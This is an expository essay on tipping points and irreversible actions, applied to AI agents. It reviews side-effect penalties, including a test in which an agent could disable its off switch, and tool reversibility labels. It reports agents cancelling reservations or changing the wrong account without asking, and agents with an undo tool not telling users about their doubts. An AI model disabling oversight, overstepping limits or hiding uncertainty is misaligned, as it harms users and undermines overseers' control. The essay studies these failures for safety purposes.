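If people's responses mute the warning signals in ecosystem data, the signals may still appear in data about the people. *Tipping points in coupled human–environment system models* (Farahbakhsh, Bauch and Anand, 2024) reviewed the few modelling studies that compared the two. In those studies, only the human data gave reliable warnings. The useful measures were the share of people who favoured conservation in a forest model, and harvesters' average profits and catch per unit of effort in models of shared resources.

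They suggest the best variable may be the one closest to the driver. In the Michigan lake experiment, warning signs appeared earlier in species that interacted directly with the added bass than in species further removed. When the driver is human behaviour, measures of that behaviour should change first. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent is the record of its own actions. This fits the evidence from the planting log and the rotor speeds.

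This evidence is promising but limited. It comes mostly from models, and the review included only models with clear tipping behaviour, so it cannot show how often such measures would give false alarms in systems without a threshold. *Modelling coupled human–environment complexity for the future of the biosphere* adds that coupling people to an environment creates more kinds of regime shift, which makes it harder to predict what would follow a warning.

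### Whose push was it?

An agent cannot tell from a rise in AC1 alone what caused it. The agent may have added animals to the pasture, a neighbour may have done so, or a dry year may have slowed plant growth. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes recommend monitoring human pressures alongside the state of the ecosystem. Without records of both, an agent has no basis for judging how much each cause contributed.

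Good records allow a rough calculation of how much each party contributed to the decline in recovery rate. Near a fold, the square of the recovery rate falls linearly as pressure rises, so each party's share of the decline in that square equals its share of the added pressure. If grazing rises from c = 2.0 to c = 2.5, with the agent adding 0.2 and its neighbours 0.3, the agent accounts for 40 per cent of the decline. This assumes that everyone's animals graze alike and that nothing else changed.

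An experiment would require fewer assumptions. An agent with many similar pastures could choose at random which ones get extra animals, then compare how quickly the two groups recover. Droughts and neighbours should affect both groups about equally, so the difference would be due to the agent. With only one pasture, the agent could raise and lower stocking at random times, but it would have to wait several recovery times after each change. These waits get longer near the threshold because recovery slows, so the agent's effect is much easier to identify long before the threshold, when doing so seems least urgent.

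An agent's share of the pressure can also be a poor guide to action. Suppose other herds already account for c = 2.5 and the agent adds 0.15. The agent is responsible for under 6 per cent of the grazing, yet the pasture would not collapse without its animals. The agent needs to know whether the total would stay below the threshold if it held back.

### Many agents, each adding a little

Suppose 100 agents share a pasture at c = 2.0, and each raises c by 0.007. Together they raise it to 2.7, and the pasture collapses. One agent acting alone would raise AC1 by less than 0.002, and detecting a change that small would take around a million observations. Each agent could test its own action carefully, correctly find no measurable effect, and still contribute to the collapse.

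Agents can also hide the danger from one another. Suppose that at c = 2.6 each of the 100 agents applies a correction of 0.005, for a total of 0.5. An agent that subtracts only its own correction from the measured recovery rate gets 0.533 and concludes that the pasture is recovering well by itself. If all the agents then react to bad news by strengthening their corrections tenfold, the longest delay the pasture can tolerate drops from 3.3 units of time to about 0.3. A change that would be harmless from one agent could then set off growing swings because all 100 make it.

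Both problems require the agents to share their planned actions and corrections, add them up, and compare the total with a common limit before anyone acts. Better statistics would not solve either one. The pasture's stability then depends on the agents continuing to report honestly and keep to the limit.

Lade, Tavoni and colleagues (2013), in *Regime shifts in a social-ecological system*, show that this cooperation can have its own threshold. In their model, harvesters share a resource, and those who take only a fair amount shun those who take too much. As conditions worsen, cooperation suddenly collapses and the harvesters overexploit the resource. Several drivers can cause this, alone or in combination. The regime shift disappeared when Lade and colleagues left out the harvesters' changing behaviour, so a study of the resource alone would have missed the risk.

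The breakdown can be even harder to see coming if some harvesters cooperate only while enough others do. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe a model in which unconditional cooperators gradually turn into conditional ones. Their harvests do not change, so the shift is not visible in the resource or the catch records. Once enough others overharvest, the conditional cooperators all stop cooperating at about the same time, and the pressure on the resource jumps.

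The harvesters in these models stand for people, and AI agents may copy or punish one another differently. But agents that run on the same AI model could well share the same breaking point, which would make such a cascade more abrupt. A record of each agent's past actions would not reveal that breaking point, but the people responsible for the agents could look for it by simulating widespread overharvesting and seeing which agents keep to the limit.

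## Can AI agents tell which of their actions cannot be undone?

AI agents can often recognise a single action they cannot undo, such as sending an email, but they are much worse at noticing when a series of reversible actions is about to become irreversible. Early researchers tried to measure how many options an action closes off in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Today's agents mostly use language models and act by calling software tools, so recent work labels the tools and tries to reverse their effects.

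### Counting what an action closes off

Suppose a robot gets a reward for crossing a room quickly, and a vase is on the shortest path. The robot breaks the vase because the reward includes no penalty for doing so. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) proposed reducing the reward by a penalty that depends on how many situations the robot can no longer bring about.

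They define the reachability of state y from state x, written R(x; y), as γᴺ averaged over chance, where N is the number of steps the best route takes and γ is a discount of at most 1. A state that the agent can never reach scores 0. With γ = 1, delay costs nothing and R is the probability of ever getting there. The penalty, called relative reachability, is

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

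Here s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, and the sum runs over all |S| possible states x.

A shelf holds three vases, each either intact or broken, so there are eight possible states. With all the vases intact, the agent can reach all eight. If it breaks one, it can no longer reach the four states in which that vase is intact, so with γ = 1 the penalty is 4/8 = 0.5. If it breaks all three, it can no longer reach seven of the states, and the penalty is 7/8 = 0.875. An older measure, which looked only at whether the agent could return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so an agent that had broken one vase would have no reason to spare the others.

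The penalty is a cost, which a large enough reward can outweigh. An agent told to make an omelette can still break eggs.

### What would have happened anyway?

The changes an agent is penalized for depend on the baseline, the state with which the penalty compares the current one. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized for every irreversible change in its surroundings, including those it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish moves along a belt toward a hungry customer. Agents with the relative reachability penalty took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it.

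The baseline can instead be the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted. The agent is then no longer penalized for the eaten sushi, but it may have an incentive to undo what it was rewarded for. One agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt, then put the vase back on the belt because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

They compared each action with doing nothing for that one step. This removes the incentive to put the vase back, but it misses delayed effects. When an agent places a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing at that step. So they simulated two futures, one in which the agent acts and then stays idle and one in which it is idle throughout, and compared them over time.

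Even this can go wrong when inaction is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of driving on a winding road, where doing nothing always leads to a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. The pasture from the previous section has the same problem at c = 2.7, where only the agent's constant planting keeps the vegetation alive. Doing nothing there leads to collapse, so the agent would receive no penalty for causing a collapse.

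Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with achievable goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra goals and charges it for changing its ability to pursue them:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could earn for goal i by taking action a in state s and then pursuing that goal as well as possible. The penalty covers gains as well as losses because an agent that disabled its own off switch would become more able to achieve its goals. The extra goals can be random, and in small grid worlds as few as five were enough to prevent most side effects. This suggests that actions that make one goal harder to achieve tend to do the same to many others.

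The simplest version still failed a test with an off switch, because the shutdown was delayed. The agent could disable the switch at either of its first two steps. The penalty compared disabling it at once with waiting one step, after which the agent could still disable it, so the penalty was only 1. Comparing it with being shut down would have given a penalty of 250, at the discount Turner and colleagues used. Agents that simulated several steps of inaction avoided this error.

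All of these tests used tiny simulated worlds. Krakovna and colleagues computed reachability between every pair of states and used a perfect model to predict the effects of inaction. They acknowledge that the exact measure is impractical for anything more complex.

### Learning from experience

An agent without a model of its environment can look for events that always happen in the same order. *There Is No Turning Back* (2021) trains a network to put pairs of observations in chronological order. Broken vases always come after intact ones, so it can order that pair with near certainty. Open and closed doors come in either order, so its accuracy on that pair is near chance. An action is probably irreversible if the state it leads to almost always comes later than the state it started from.

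These estimates depend on who was acting when the data were collected. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a practitioner of kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing pottery, whose records would show broken vases becoming intact. The paper's method avoids this problem by learning from random behaviour, but random behaviour rarely explores a complex world well.

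*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) uses a more direct test. After each action, the agent checks whether it gets back to the earlier state within K steps, and it keeps a running average of the results. It also steps back whenever an action turns out much worse than expected. In a simple cliff-walking game, the method reduced falls by more than 99.8 per cent, mostly because of the stepping back. But the agent stepped back by having the simulator return it to its previous position, which is impossible in a fishery or pasture.

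Agents can also ask a person for help. Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, trained simulated robots that could get stuck, for instance by pushing an object out of reach. When a robot predicted that it was stuck, it asked a person to reset the scene and say which of its recent states had been irreversible. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so the robot can find the first one by asking about the middle of the record and then repeatedly halving the part that remains. For a record of 30,000 steps, this takes about 15 questions. On the harder tasks, the robots needed only about 100 resets in 3 million steps of training.

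This method assumes that the person can recognise an irreversible state and that it is acceptable for the robot to enter some while learning. A person may not notice that a pasture has just passed its threshold, because it still looks green. A fishery manager has only one stock to learn on, so a collapse caused while learning could not be undone.

### Labels for tool calls

Language-model agents usually act through documented tools, so people can label many actions in advance by whether they can be undone. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) use four classes: actions that change nothing (reading a file), actions with an exact inverse (creating a file), actions that allow only compensation (booking a ticket that can be cancelled for a fee), and irreversible actions (settling a payment). They point out that better planning cannot remove the cost of compensation once the agent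 has acted, and that only different tools or a different order of work can.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) introduces a five-level scale, from R0 for calls that only read to R4 for the hardest to undo, and applies it to 536 real tools. An action counts as exactly reversible only if three conditions hold: there is a full record of the earlier state, the agent already has permission to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Deleting a public post therefore doesn't undo it if an outsider has already seen it. Any call the system does not recognise gets R4.

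The labels are uncertain. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, he assigned the same label in 75 cases and a more severe one in 67. Safety hints from the tools' developers implied a different level for 118 of 481 tools.

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether undoing works. Restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original text but erased edits a colleague had made since. Deleting a newly created database table made the database look as it had before but destroyed a row someone else had added. So an action correctly labeled reversible can become irreversible an hour later because other people have built on the change.

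*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives actions a reversibility score from 0 to 1 instead of assigning them to classes. People first write a catalogue of what each tool changes and which other tools can reverse it. Before each action that would change something, the system searches the catalogue for a way to undo it, given the current state, and blocks the action if the score is below 0.80. A sequence of actions gets the score of its least reversible step.

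Tests of the system used six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom customer service, with 150 attempted runs for each combination of model and domain. Average task scores improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations. Four of the six models did better on airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 points, but the strongest model did worse in all three domains. A likely reason is that capable agents made fewer mistakes for the system to catch, while it still blocked actions that the task required. The scores measure completed tasks, not how much harm the system prevented.

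### Rollback and its limits

A label helps an agent decide whether to act, but an agent that has already acted needs a way to reverse the effects. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's working memory and software environment together to an earlier checkpoint, while keeping a record of what failed. This works for files and programs that the system controls. For changes elsewhere, the agent has to run a compensating action, such as a refund. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that one system that relies on compensating actions works only if they exist and succeed.

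*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes software that logs each tool call and runs compensating actions if something fails. If it finds no compensating action for a tool, the software treats the tool as having no side effects. This default is the opposite of Waghmare and Sufi's and seems dangerous, because a missing compensating action may mean that nobody can undo the effect. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents' memory, found rollback of any kind in only 27 of 435 works, and reports that reversing effects on the outside world is even rarer.

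Agents also make errors because they do not know whether an action has taken effect. For example, if an agent charges a customer and the connection drops before the reply arrives, the charge may or may not have gone through. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 12 workflows and two small open models. The agents completed 83.5 per cent of the tasks when nothing went wrong. When the reply was lost, they recovered correctly in only 46.7 per cent of the cases they could otherwise handle. Agents that simply tried again caused duplicate effects, such as a second charge, in 53 per cent of trials.

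Larger commercial models showed the same gap between doing tasks and recovering from faults. Recovery improved most when the server could recognise a repeated request by its unique key and ignore it. On the three workflows with this feature, agents recovered 100 per cent of the time when they supplied keys. On five workflows without any protection, retrying caused a duplicate every time.

### Acting on part of the evidence

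Even an agent that knows an action is irreversible may take it too early. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, a small change turned a task the agent should carry out into one it should refuse or ask about. Agents had to handle both tasks correctly to pass a pair, so always acting or always refusing would score zero, and choosing at random would score at most 25 per cent. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5 per cent of pairs. Some agents cancelled a flight, found that no suitable replacement existed, and only then told the user.

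Newer models are more careful, but only if something prompts them to check. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) studies what agents do when a tool shows them only part of the evidence. In a typical task, a user asks the agent to cancel Sophia Silva's flight reservation, and two people have that name. Cancelling is irreversible, so the agent should find out which one the user means.

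They wrote 16 such tasks and varied what the search tool returned. With few exceptions, they ran each version 80 times on each of 36 earlier agents. They also ran selected versions on three of the newest models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra). The table shows how often the agents went ahead with the action.

| What exists and what the search returned | Earlier agents | Newest models |
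|---|---|---|
| One record exists, and the search shows it | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two exist, and the search shows only one | 79% | 93–100% |
| The same, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| The same, with a count of two matches | 54% | 0% |
| Two exist, and the search shows both | 20% | 0% |

When the tool gave a count of the records, the newest models always opened the second one and then never cancelled the reservation. Many earlier agents still cancelled the reservation they could see, even though they could report the count correctly when asked. When nothing revealed the second record, the newest models cancelled about as often as when there was only one record.

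Better reasoning could not have fixed that last case. Zhao and colleagues prove that if an agent can read only the same information in two situations, it must act equally often in both before it asks a question. A more cautious prompt makes the agent act less often in both. The lost reply in the payment example causes the same problem because the agent sees the same error whether or not the charge went through.

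A further test added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated shop. When the search tool returned the wrong customer first, 13 earlier agents changed that customer's account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. A tool that required a matching street address prevented this without lowering the number of completed tasks, as long as the customer knew the address and gave it truthfully.

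Making an action reversible can also encourage carelessness. When Zhao and colleagues gave 13 earlier agents an undo tool, agents that had previously held back acted more often. Twelve agents acted despite a count of two, and 11 of them told the user about the doubt in at most half of those cases. Users would therefore often not have known there was anything to undo.

### The step that passes the threshold

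Most of these systems judge each action separately, which works poorly when a driver changes slowly. Suppose an agent starts the pasture at c = 2.0 and raises grazing by 0.01 at a time. It could undo any of the first 60 steps by removing the animals it added. The 61st step takes c to 2.61, past the threshold of 2.604, and the pasture collapses. Because of hysteresis, reversing the collapse requires bringing c below 1.787, which takes 83 steps of the same size.

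The action "add a few animals" would get the same label all 61 times. The step that causes the collapse also looks ordinary at first, because the plants start to decline at a rate of 0.0096 per unit of time, compared with 0.0097 for the harmless step from c = 2.50 to 2.51. The collapse can't be attributed to any one step alone, because leaving out any of the 61 would have kept c at 2.60.

The collapse is slow, so the agent can still prevent it for a while. Without random shocks, the plants take about 105 units of time to fall from 5 to 1, and the necessary cut in grazing grows as they fall:

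| Time since the 61st step | Plants remaining | Highest c that still saves the pasture |
|---|---|---|
| 67 | 4.56 | 2.60 |
| 96 | 3.69 | 2.50 |
| 103 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| After the collapse | 0.44 | just under 1.787 |

For the first 67 units, the last step is still reversible in the ordinary sense. It becomes irreversible while the agent is doing nothing, and a measure that compares each action with inaction gives inaction zero penalty. If the agent used a log after the collapse to reverse all 61 steps, every tool call would succeed and c would return to 2.0, but the pasture would stay overgrazed.

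Combining the scores for individual steps does not solve this. *POLAR*'s rule gives a sequence the score of its weakest step, so 61 steps that each score 0.95 still score 0.95 together. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, do treat risk as cumulative. If each of N actions independently has a probability p of contributing to an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one is

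1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each action has an independent probability p = 0.001 of causing collapse, the chance of at least one collapse in N = 1,000 actions is 63 per cent. This is a good reason to limit the number of risky actions, but a threshold works differently. Again assuming no shocks, the first 60 steps carry no risk of collapse by themselves, and the 61st makes it certain unless someone intervenes. An agent that estimated p from the first 60 steps would get zero.

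### Would a correct model be enough?

Defenders of reachability measures can reasonably reply that the fault lies in the agent's model and its handling of delayed effects, not in the idea of reachability. Rahaman and colleagues show that their measure is additive, so a chain of fully reversible steps is itself fully reversible. If an agent labels every step reversible but the whole chain is irreversible, at least one label must be wrong. Relative reachability would find that step if the agent had a correct model of the pasture and simulated inaction for long enough, because the simulated plants survive with c held at 2.60 but collapse with c held at 2.61.

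This reply seems right, but it requires a long simulation. Turner and colleagues' planning agents looked nine steps ahead. If one step is one unit of time, the plants would have declined by only about 1.5 per cent over those nine steps.

The penalty would also depend on how much control the agent has over grazing. If it can remove every animal at once, the pasture recovers in about 4 units of time. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 per unit, the dense state's reachability then falls only from 1 to 0.96. If the agent can change c by only 0.01 per unit, recovery takes at least 83 units and reachability is at most 0.43. If neighbours' herds keep c above 1.787, reachability is zero. If the agent ignores delay by setting γ = 1, a collapse it could eventually reverse incurs no penalty, however long people must live without the pasture.

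Getting the correct model is harder. An agent that had only seen c at or below 2.60 would have watched the plants recover after every change, and a network trained on that experience would have learned that changes in grazing are reversible. Zhao and colleagues' proof applies here too. If a threshold at 2.604 would produce the same readings so far as a threshold at 2.7, the agent will take the next step equally often in both cases.

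The two cases do differ in how quickly the pasture recovers, and a reversibility test with a deadline could detect this. Suppose the agent raises c by 0.01, waits for the plants to settle, then lowers c again and times their return. The plants take about 5 units of time to recover nine tenths of the change at c = 2.0, 12 at c = 2.5 and 60 at c = 2.6. With a deadline of 20 units, Sorstkins and colleagues' test would in effect measure critical slowing down, and the agent's steps would start to fail it at about c = 2.57, four steps before the one that causes the collapse.

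It would also have the same weakness. At c = 2.5, the test moves the plants by only about 0.05, while random shocks of strength s = 0.12 typically move them by about 0.19, so the agent would have to repeat the test many times to see the difference. A simpler safeguard is to keep a running total of grazing by all agents. Waghmare and Sufi's software records whether an agent has read data earlier in a session and, if so, applies stricter limits to what the agent may send out afterwards. A similar rule could require approval once total grazing reached a common limit, but someone would have to set that limit without knowing where the threshold is.

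## How should an agent act when it does not know where the threshold is?

Someone has to set a specific limit on total grazing before anyone knows where the pasture would collapse. The right limit depends on what the agent gains by going further, how much harm a collapse would do, how soon it would show and how quickly the agent could back away. Economists have studied such choices since 1976, when Murray Kemp asked how fast to eat a cake of unknown size. Their models mostly leave out early warning signals, and ecologists who study those signals have seldom worked out how a manager should respond to one.

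### How much notice is enough?

Lead time is the time between a usable warning and the last moment when action can still prevent the shift. In 2009 Reinette Biggs, Stephen Carpenter and William Brock examined it in a model of a sport fishery in northern Wisconsin. Large fish eat small fish, and the small fish eat the young of the large ones, so either kind can dominate the lake. The large fish can lose their dominance because anglers catch them or because people who build houses on the shore remove trees that would otherwise fall into the water and shelter their young.

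People can cut angling quickly, but restoring a shoreline is slow. *Spotting early warnings of ecosystem collapse* (Environmental Research Web, 2009) reports that cutting angling could still prevent a permanent change ten years into a lake's shift. When shoreline development was the cause, restoration had to begin at least 45 years before the shift started. Carpenter's explanation is that the trees take too long to grow (Devitt, *Study*, 2009).

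Large increases in the indicators appeared only once a shift had begun. Acting then would be soon enough to save the lake if the threat were angling, but at least 45 years too late if it were building. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Turning back from the brink* (2010) reports the study's recommendations that managers should act before damage is visible, and that researchers should look for a critical level of each indicator at which to act, instead of a rising trend. A critical level would be more useful than a trend but hard to set for an unfamiliar system, because normal recovery times vary so much between systems.

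The choice of indicator also affects how early a warning comes. Contamin and Ellison (2009) compared six indicators in a model of a lake filling with nutrients. In their first analyses, the indicator based on fast fluctuations gave the earliest warning, even with incomplete information about what was driving the lake. Pace and colleagues (2017) reported that intervening in a real lake when its warning signals rose could reverse a shift.

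An AI agent can remove some delays but not others. Suppose the pressure on the pasture rises by 0.01 a year and an alarm goes off at c = 2.57, which leaves 3.4 years before the threshold. A ministry that needed five years to agree on a cut would be too late, while an agent that controlled the herd could act the same day. But the agent would still need 50 years to collect 50 yearly observations, and it could not make trees grow faster. It should therefore work out in advance how long it would take to remove each pressure it applies, and keep those that take longer to remove further from any suspected threshold.

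### Where to stop

Suppose the agent has no useful signals and knows only that the threshold lies between 2 and 3, with every value equally likely. Each unit of the driver brings a gain of 10. Crossing the threshold causes a loss of 4, but the agent detects a crossing immediately, so it can stop there and keep what it has gained. The agent starts the driver at 2 and raises it slowly.

If the agent has reached x without a crossing, the threshold must lie between x and 3. A further small step of size h gains 10h. It crosses the threshold with probability h/(3 − x), so its average cost is 4h/(3 − x). The two are equal when

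10 = 4/(3 − x), which gives x = 3 − 4/10 = 2.6

Economists call 1/(3 − x) the hazard rate, the chance of crossing the threshold per unit of driver, given that it has not been crossed so far. The general rule is to stop where the gain from another unit equals the hazard rate times the damage from crossing. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, trace this result to 1994 work by Yacov Tsur and Amos Zemel.

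The best stopping point is surprisingly dangerous. An agent that plans to stop at 2.6 has a 60 per cent chance of crossing the threshold on the way:

| Planned stop | Chance of crossing | Average net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 20% | 1.00 |
| 2.4 | 40% | 1.60 |
| 2.5 | 50% | 1.75 |
| 2.6 | 60% | 1.80 |
| 2.8 | 80% | 1.60 |

The agent accepts this risk because the damage is less than the gain from half a unit of driver. If the damage were 9, it should stop at 2.1, and if the damage were 10 or more, it should not go past 2. An agent can therefore maximise its expected gain correctly and still be more likely than not to cause the shift. *When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe* (Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, 2018) reached a similar conclusion in a simple model with a tipping point. It compared policies that maximise welfare, policies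 that are sustainable and policies that stay within a safe range, and found that meeting one of these standards did not guarantee meeting another.

Stopping at 2.5 instead of 2.6 reduces the average net gain by about 3 per cent and the chance of crossing the threshold by ten percentage points. An agent's designers could reasonably accept that loss, especially if they are unsure of the damage figure.

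Under the theory, the agent should also never retreat. If it takes over a system already at 2.7 and no shift has occurred, it should stay there, because 2.7 has turned out to be below the threshold. This advice fails when there are random shocks. The pasture at c = 2.6 is on the safe side of its threshold, but a drought that kills 9 per cent of the plants would tip it.

Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues (2025) add random fluctuations to the problem in *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points*. Their decision-maker draws on a reserve that rises and falls by chance and tips if it drops to an unknown level. The decision-maker learns about that level only when the reserve reaches a new low, which is also the only time the reserve can tip. They find that under some conditions no best policy exists, and the decision-maker does better the faster it runs the reserve down to find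 the tipping point. An agent might run down a real fishery in the same way if its designers had set the penalty for tipping too low.

### When a crossing does not show at once

The pasture took about 100 units of time to collapse after the step that passed its threshold, and it looked healthy for most of that time. An agent following the stopping rule would take the lack of visible trouble during that period as proof of safety.

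Suppose the agent jumps from 2 to 2.6 in one go, and a crossing takes ten years on average to show, with the same chance of showing in each year. Just after the jump, the chance that the agent has crossed is 60 per cent. Each quiet year lowers it, and after t years it is

0.6e^(−t/10) / (0.6e^(−t/10) + 0.4)

This gives a probability of 36 per cent after 10 years, 17 per cent after 20 and 7 per cent after 30. Liski and Salanié call this probability the "legacy of the past". It depends on how the agent reached the current level as well as on the level itself. If the agent had climbed evenly from 2 to 2.6 over those 30 years, its chance of having crossed the threshold would be 32 per cent on arrival, even though the level would be the same and no shift would have been observed in either case. An agent therefore needs a dated log of its own actions to judge its risk.

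The legacy changes the stopping rule. Write π for its value. If we ignore the fact that later damage counts for less, the agent should stop where

gain = (1 − π) × hazard rate × damage + π × extra damage per unit of driver

The last term is the additional harm from a higher driver if a shift is already on its way. For the agent at 2.6 after ten quiet years, π = 0.36 and the hazard rate times the damage is 10. If the driver's level does not affect the damage, the last term is zero and the right-hand side is only 6.4, so under the rule, the agent should go further. Liski and Salanié describe this as fatalism, because the agent takes what gains it can before a shift that may be coming anyway.

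If each extra unit of driver instead adds 20 to the damage, the right-hand side is 13.6 and the agent should hold back. Liski and Salanié show that the best policy in such cases can be to cut the driver sharply, wait while the legacy fades, and then raise the driver to its old level or higher. Their main example is an epidemic that could overwhelm hospitals, where a strict early lockdown is followed by a gradual reopening.

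Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, find something close to fatalism in a related model. Their decision-maker is cautious at first, but stops holding back once it is nearly certain that it has passed the threshold. This is rational in both models because nobody can stop a catastrophe once it is triggered.

Many real shifts, by contrast, can still be stopped for some time after the step that triggers them. In the pasture, removing one step's worth of animals was enough to prevent the collapse for the first 67 units of time after the fatal step. An agent that reasoned like these decision-makers could give up on the pasture while a small cut would still save it. Before it treats a shift as inevitable, the agent has to know whether anyone can still reverse it, which depends mainly on how fast the driver can fall, as in the Wisconsin fishery.

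### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, argued that it can be worth delaying an irreversible decision when its consequences are uncertain. Waiting keeps the other options open until more is known, a benefit economists call option value.

Waiting to learn whether a step is safe can be better than taking it now, even when taking it now has a positive expected value. Suppose a step would gain 3 but has a 50 per cent chance of crossing a threshold, which would lose 4. Acting now is worth 3 − 2 = 1 on average, so it would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. Suppose also that a year's study would reveal whether the step is safe, and that the delay would reduce the gain by a tenth. An agent that waits will take the step only if it is safe, which is worth 0.5 × 2.7 = 1.35 on average.

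This works only if information arrives while the agent waits. In the stopping problem it does not, because an agent that pauses at 2.4 learns nothing about thresholds above 2.4. Guillouet and Martimort similarly criticize the older theory for treating information as arriving from outside, when in many environmental problems the decision-maker's own actions determine what it learns. Early warning signals could supply the missing information. The agent can hold the driver constant and measure the recovery rate, from natural fluctuations or small test disturbances, without moving closer to the threshold.

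Option value also affects which mistakes an agent should prefer. *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science* considers the social cost of both underestimating and overestimating tipping points. In the stopping example, suppose an agent doesn't know whether the damage is 4 or 8. The best stop is 2.6 if the damage is 4 and 2.2 if it is 8, and choosing the wrong one loses 0.8 on average in either case. But an agent that has stopped at 2.2 can continue if it later learns that the damage is only 4, whereas an agent that has already crossed the threshold gains nothing from learning that the damage is 8. An agent that expects to learn more should therefore start with the lower stop.

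### From an alarm to a decision

An indicator becomes an alarm when someone chooses the value at which to react. *Do early warning signals of tipping points lead to better decisions?* (Diekert, Heyen and colleagues, 2025) models a warning system as an indicator that rises as the tipping point approaches and a trigger value that sets off a yes-or-no signal. University of Augsburg's *Do early warning signals lead to better decisions* illustrates this with a fishery, where a scientific agency watches the stock and managers adjust the catch when they receive a signal. A lower trigger value gives more notice but causes more false alarms.

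An agent with such a system also learns something when no alarm sounds. Return to the threshold between 2 and 3, and add an alarm that sounds 0.2 before the threshold in 80 per cent of cases and never sounds falsely. The agent stops if it hears the alarm. If it hears nothing, a threshold within the next 0.2 is only a fifth as likely as it would otherwise be, so the stopping condition becomes

10 = 4 × 0.2/(2.84 − x), which gives x = 2.76

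The agent can go further than before, but its chance of crossing the threshold falls from 60 to 15 per cent, and its average net gain rises from 1.8 to 2.9.

Now suppose that this system has a threshold that gives no warning, and the agent doesn't know this. The alarm doesn't go off, so the agent continues to 2.76 and has a 76 per cent chance of crossing the threshold. Relying on a warning method that doesn't work is therefore more dangerous than having none, and several kinds of shift happen without the usual signs.

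Alarms that are often false require a different calculation. In the earlier base-rate example, one system in a hundred was approaching a shift and an alarm raised the chance to 3.9 per cent. If a pause would prevent the shift, it pays when

0.039 × damage > cost of the pause

so the damage must exceed about 26 times the cost of the pause. In general, the damage must exceed the cost by a factor of 1/p, where p is the chance of a shift. If the alarm often comes too late and a pause works only half the time, the factor doubles to about 51.

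The same calculation shows when an alarm is worth having. The table includes the lake study's best all-round indicator, which raised many false alarms.

| Information | Chance of a shift | A pause pays if damage exceeds its cost by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| No indicator | 1% | 100 |
| 80/20 indicator, alarm | 3.9% | 26 |
| 80/20 indicator, no alarm | 0.25% | 397 |
| Lake indicator, alarm | 1.2% | 82 |
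| Lake indicator, no alarm | 0.78% | 129 |

(The 80/20 indicator sounds before 80 per cent of shifts and in 20 per cent of other cases.)

The 80/20 indicator affects the decision only if a collapse would do between 26 and 397 times as much harm as a pause. At 1,000 times, the agent should pause even if the alarm hasn't sounded, and at 10 times it should carry on even if it has. The range for the lake indicator is narrower, from 82 to 129. An agent should therefore estimate this ratio before it spends years collecting data for an alarm, because the ratio alone may settle the decision.

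### The cost of constant pausing

Taken alone, the case for precaution has no limit. Under the 1/p rule, a one-in-a-million chance of disaster justifies a pause if the disaster would be more than a million times as bad as pausing. An agent that could imagine a large enough disaster from every action would therefore never act.

With an ordinary false alarm rate of 20 per cent, an agent that checks monthly and pauses for a month after each alarm will be idle a fifth of the time, even in a system nowhere near a threshold. The people who depend on the agent may well start overriding its alarms, including any that are correct.

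Pausing can also do harm, as it would in the pasture that only constant planting kept alive. An agent that pauses should stop adding pressure but continue any corrections the system depends on.

The agent would avoid much of this loss by responding in stages. After a first alarm, it could stop increasing the driver, which does little harm and is easy to reverse, and run a second test. If that test has the same error rates and also raises an alarm, the chance of a shift rises from 3.9 to 14 per cent. A more disruptive cut in the driver is then worthwhile if the shift would do more than seven times as much harm as the cut. But the second test has to be independent of the first, so the agent should measure a different variable or disturb the system slightly and time its recovery.

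People could also fix a limit in advance. *Precaution, Information and Time Inconsistency on the Value of the Precautionary Principle* treats precaution as a cap on actions that nobody can adjust for a set period. The cap is irrelevant if the decision-maker would see a threshold crossing at once, because the best plan stays best as time passes. But if a crossing would remain hidden, the decision-maker will later want to depart from its original plan. A fixed cap could then be useful for an AI agent, which might otherwise treat each month without signs of a crossing as a reason to go a little further.

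The argument for such a cap is strongest when the driver is slow to reverse, crossing the threshold would go undetected, and the damage would be permanent. When the agent can withdraw the pressure within a day and the system recovers by itself, a cap mostly makes the agent miss opportunities.

### Agents that learned from simulated collapses

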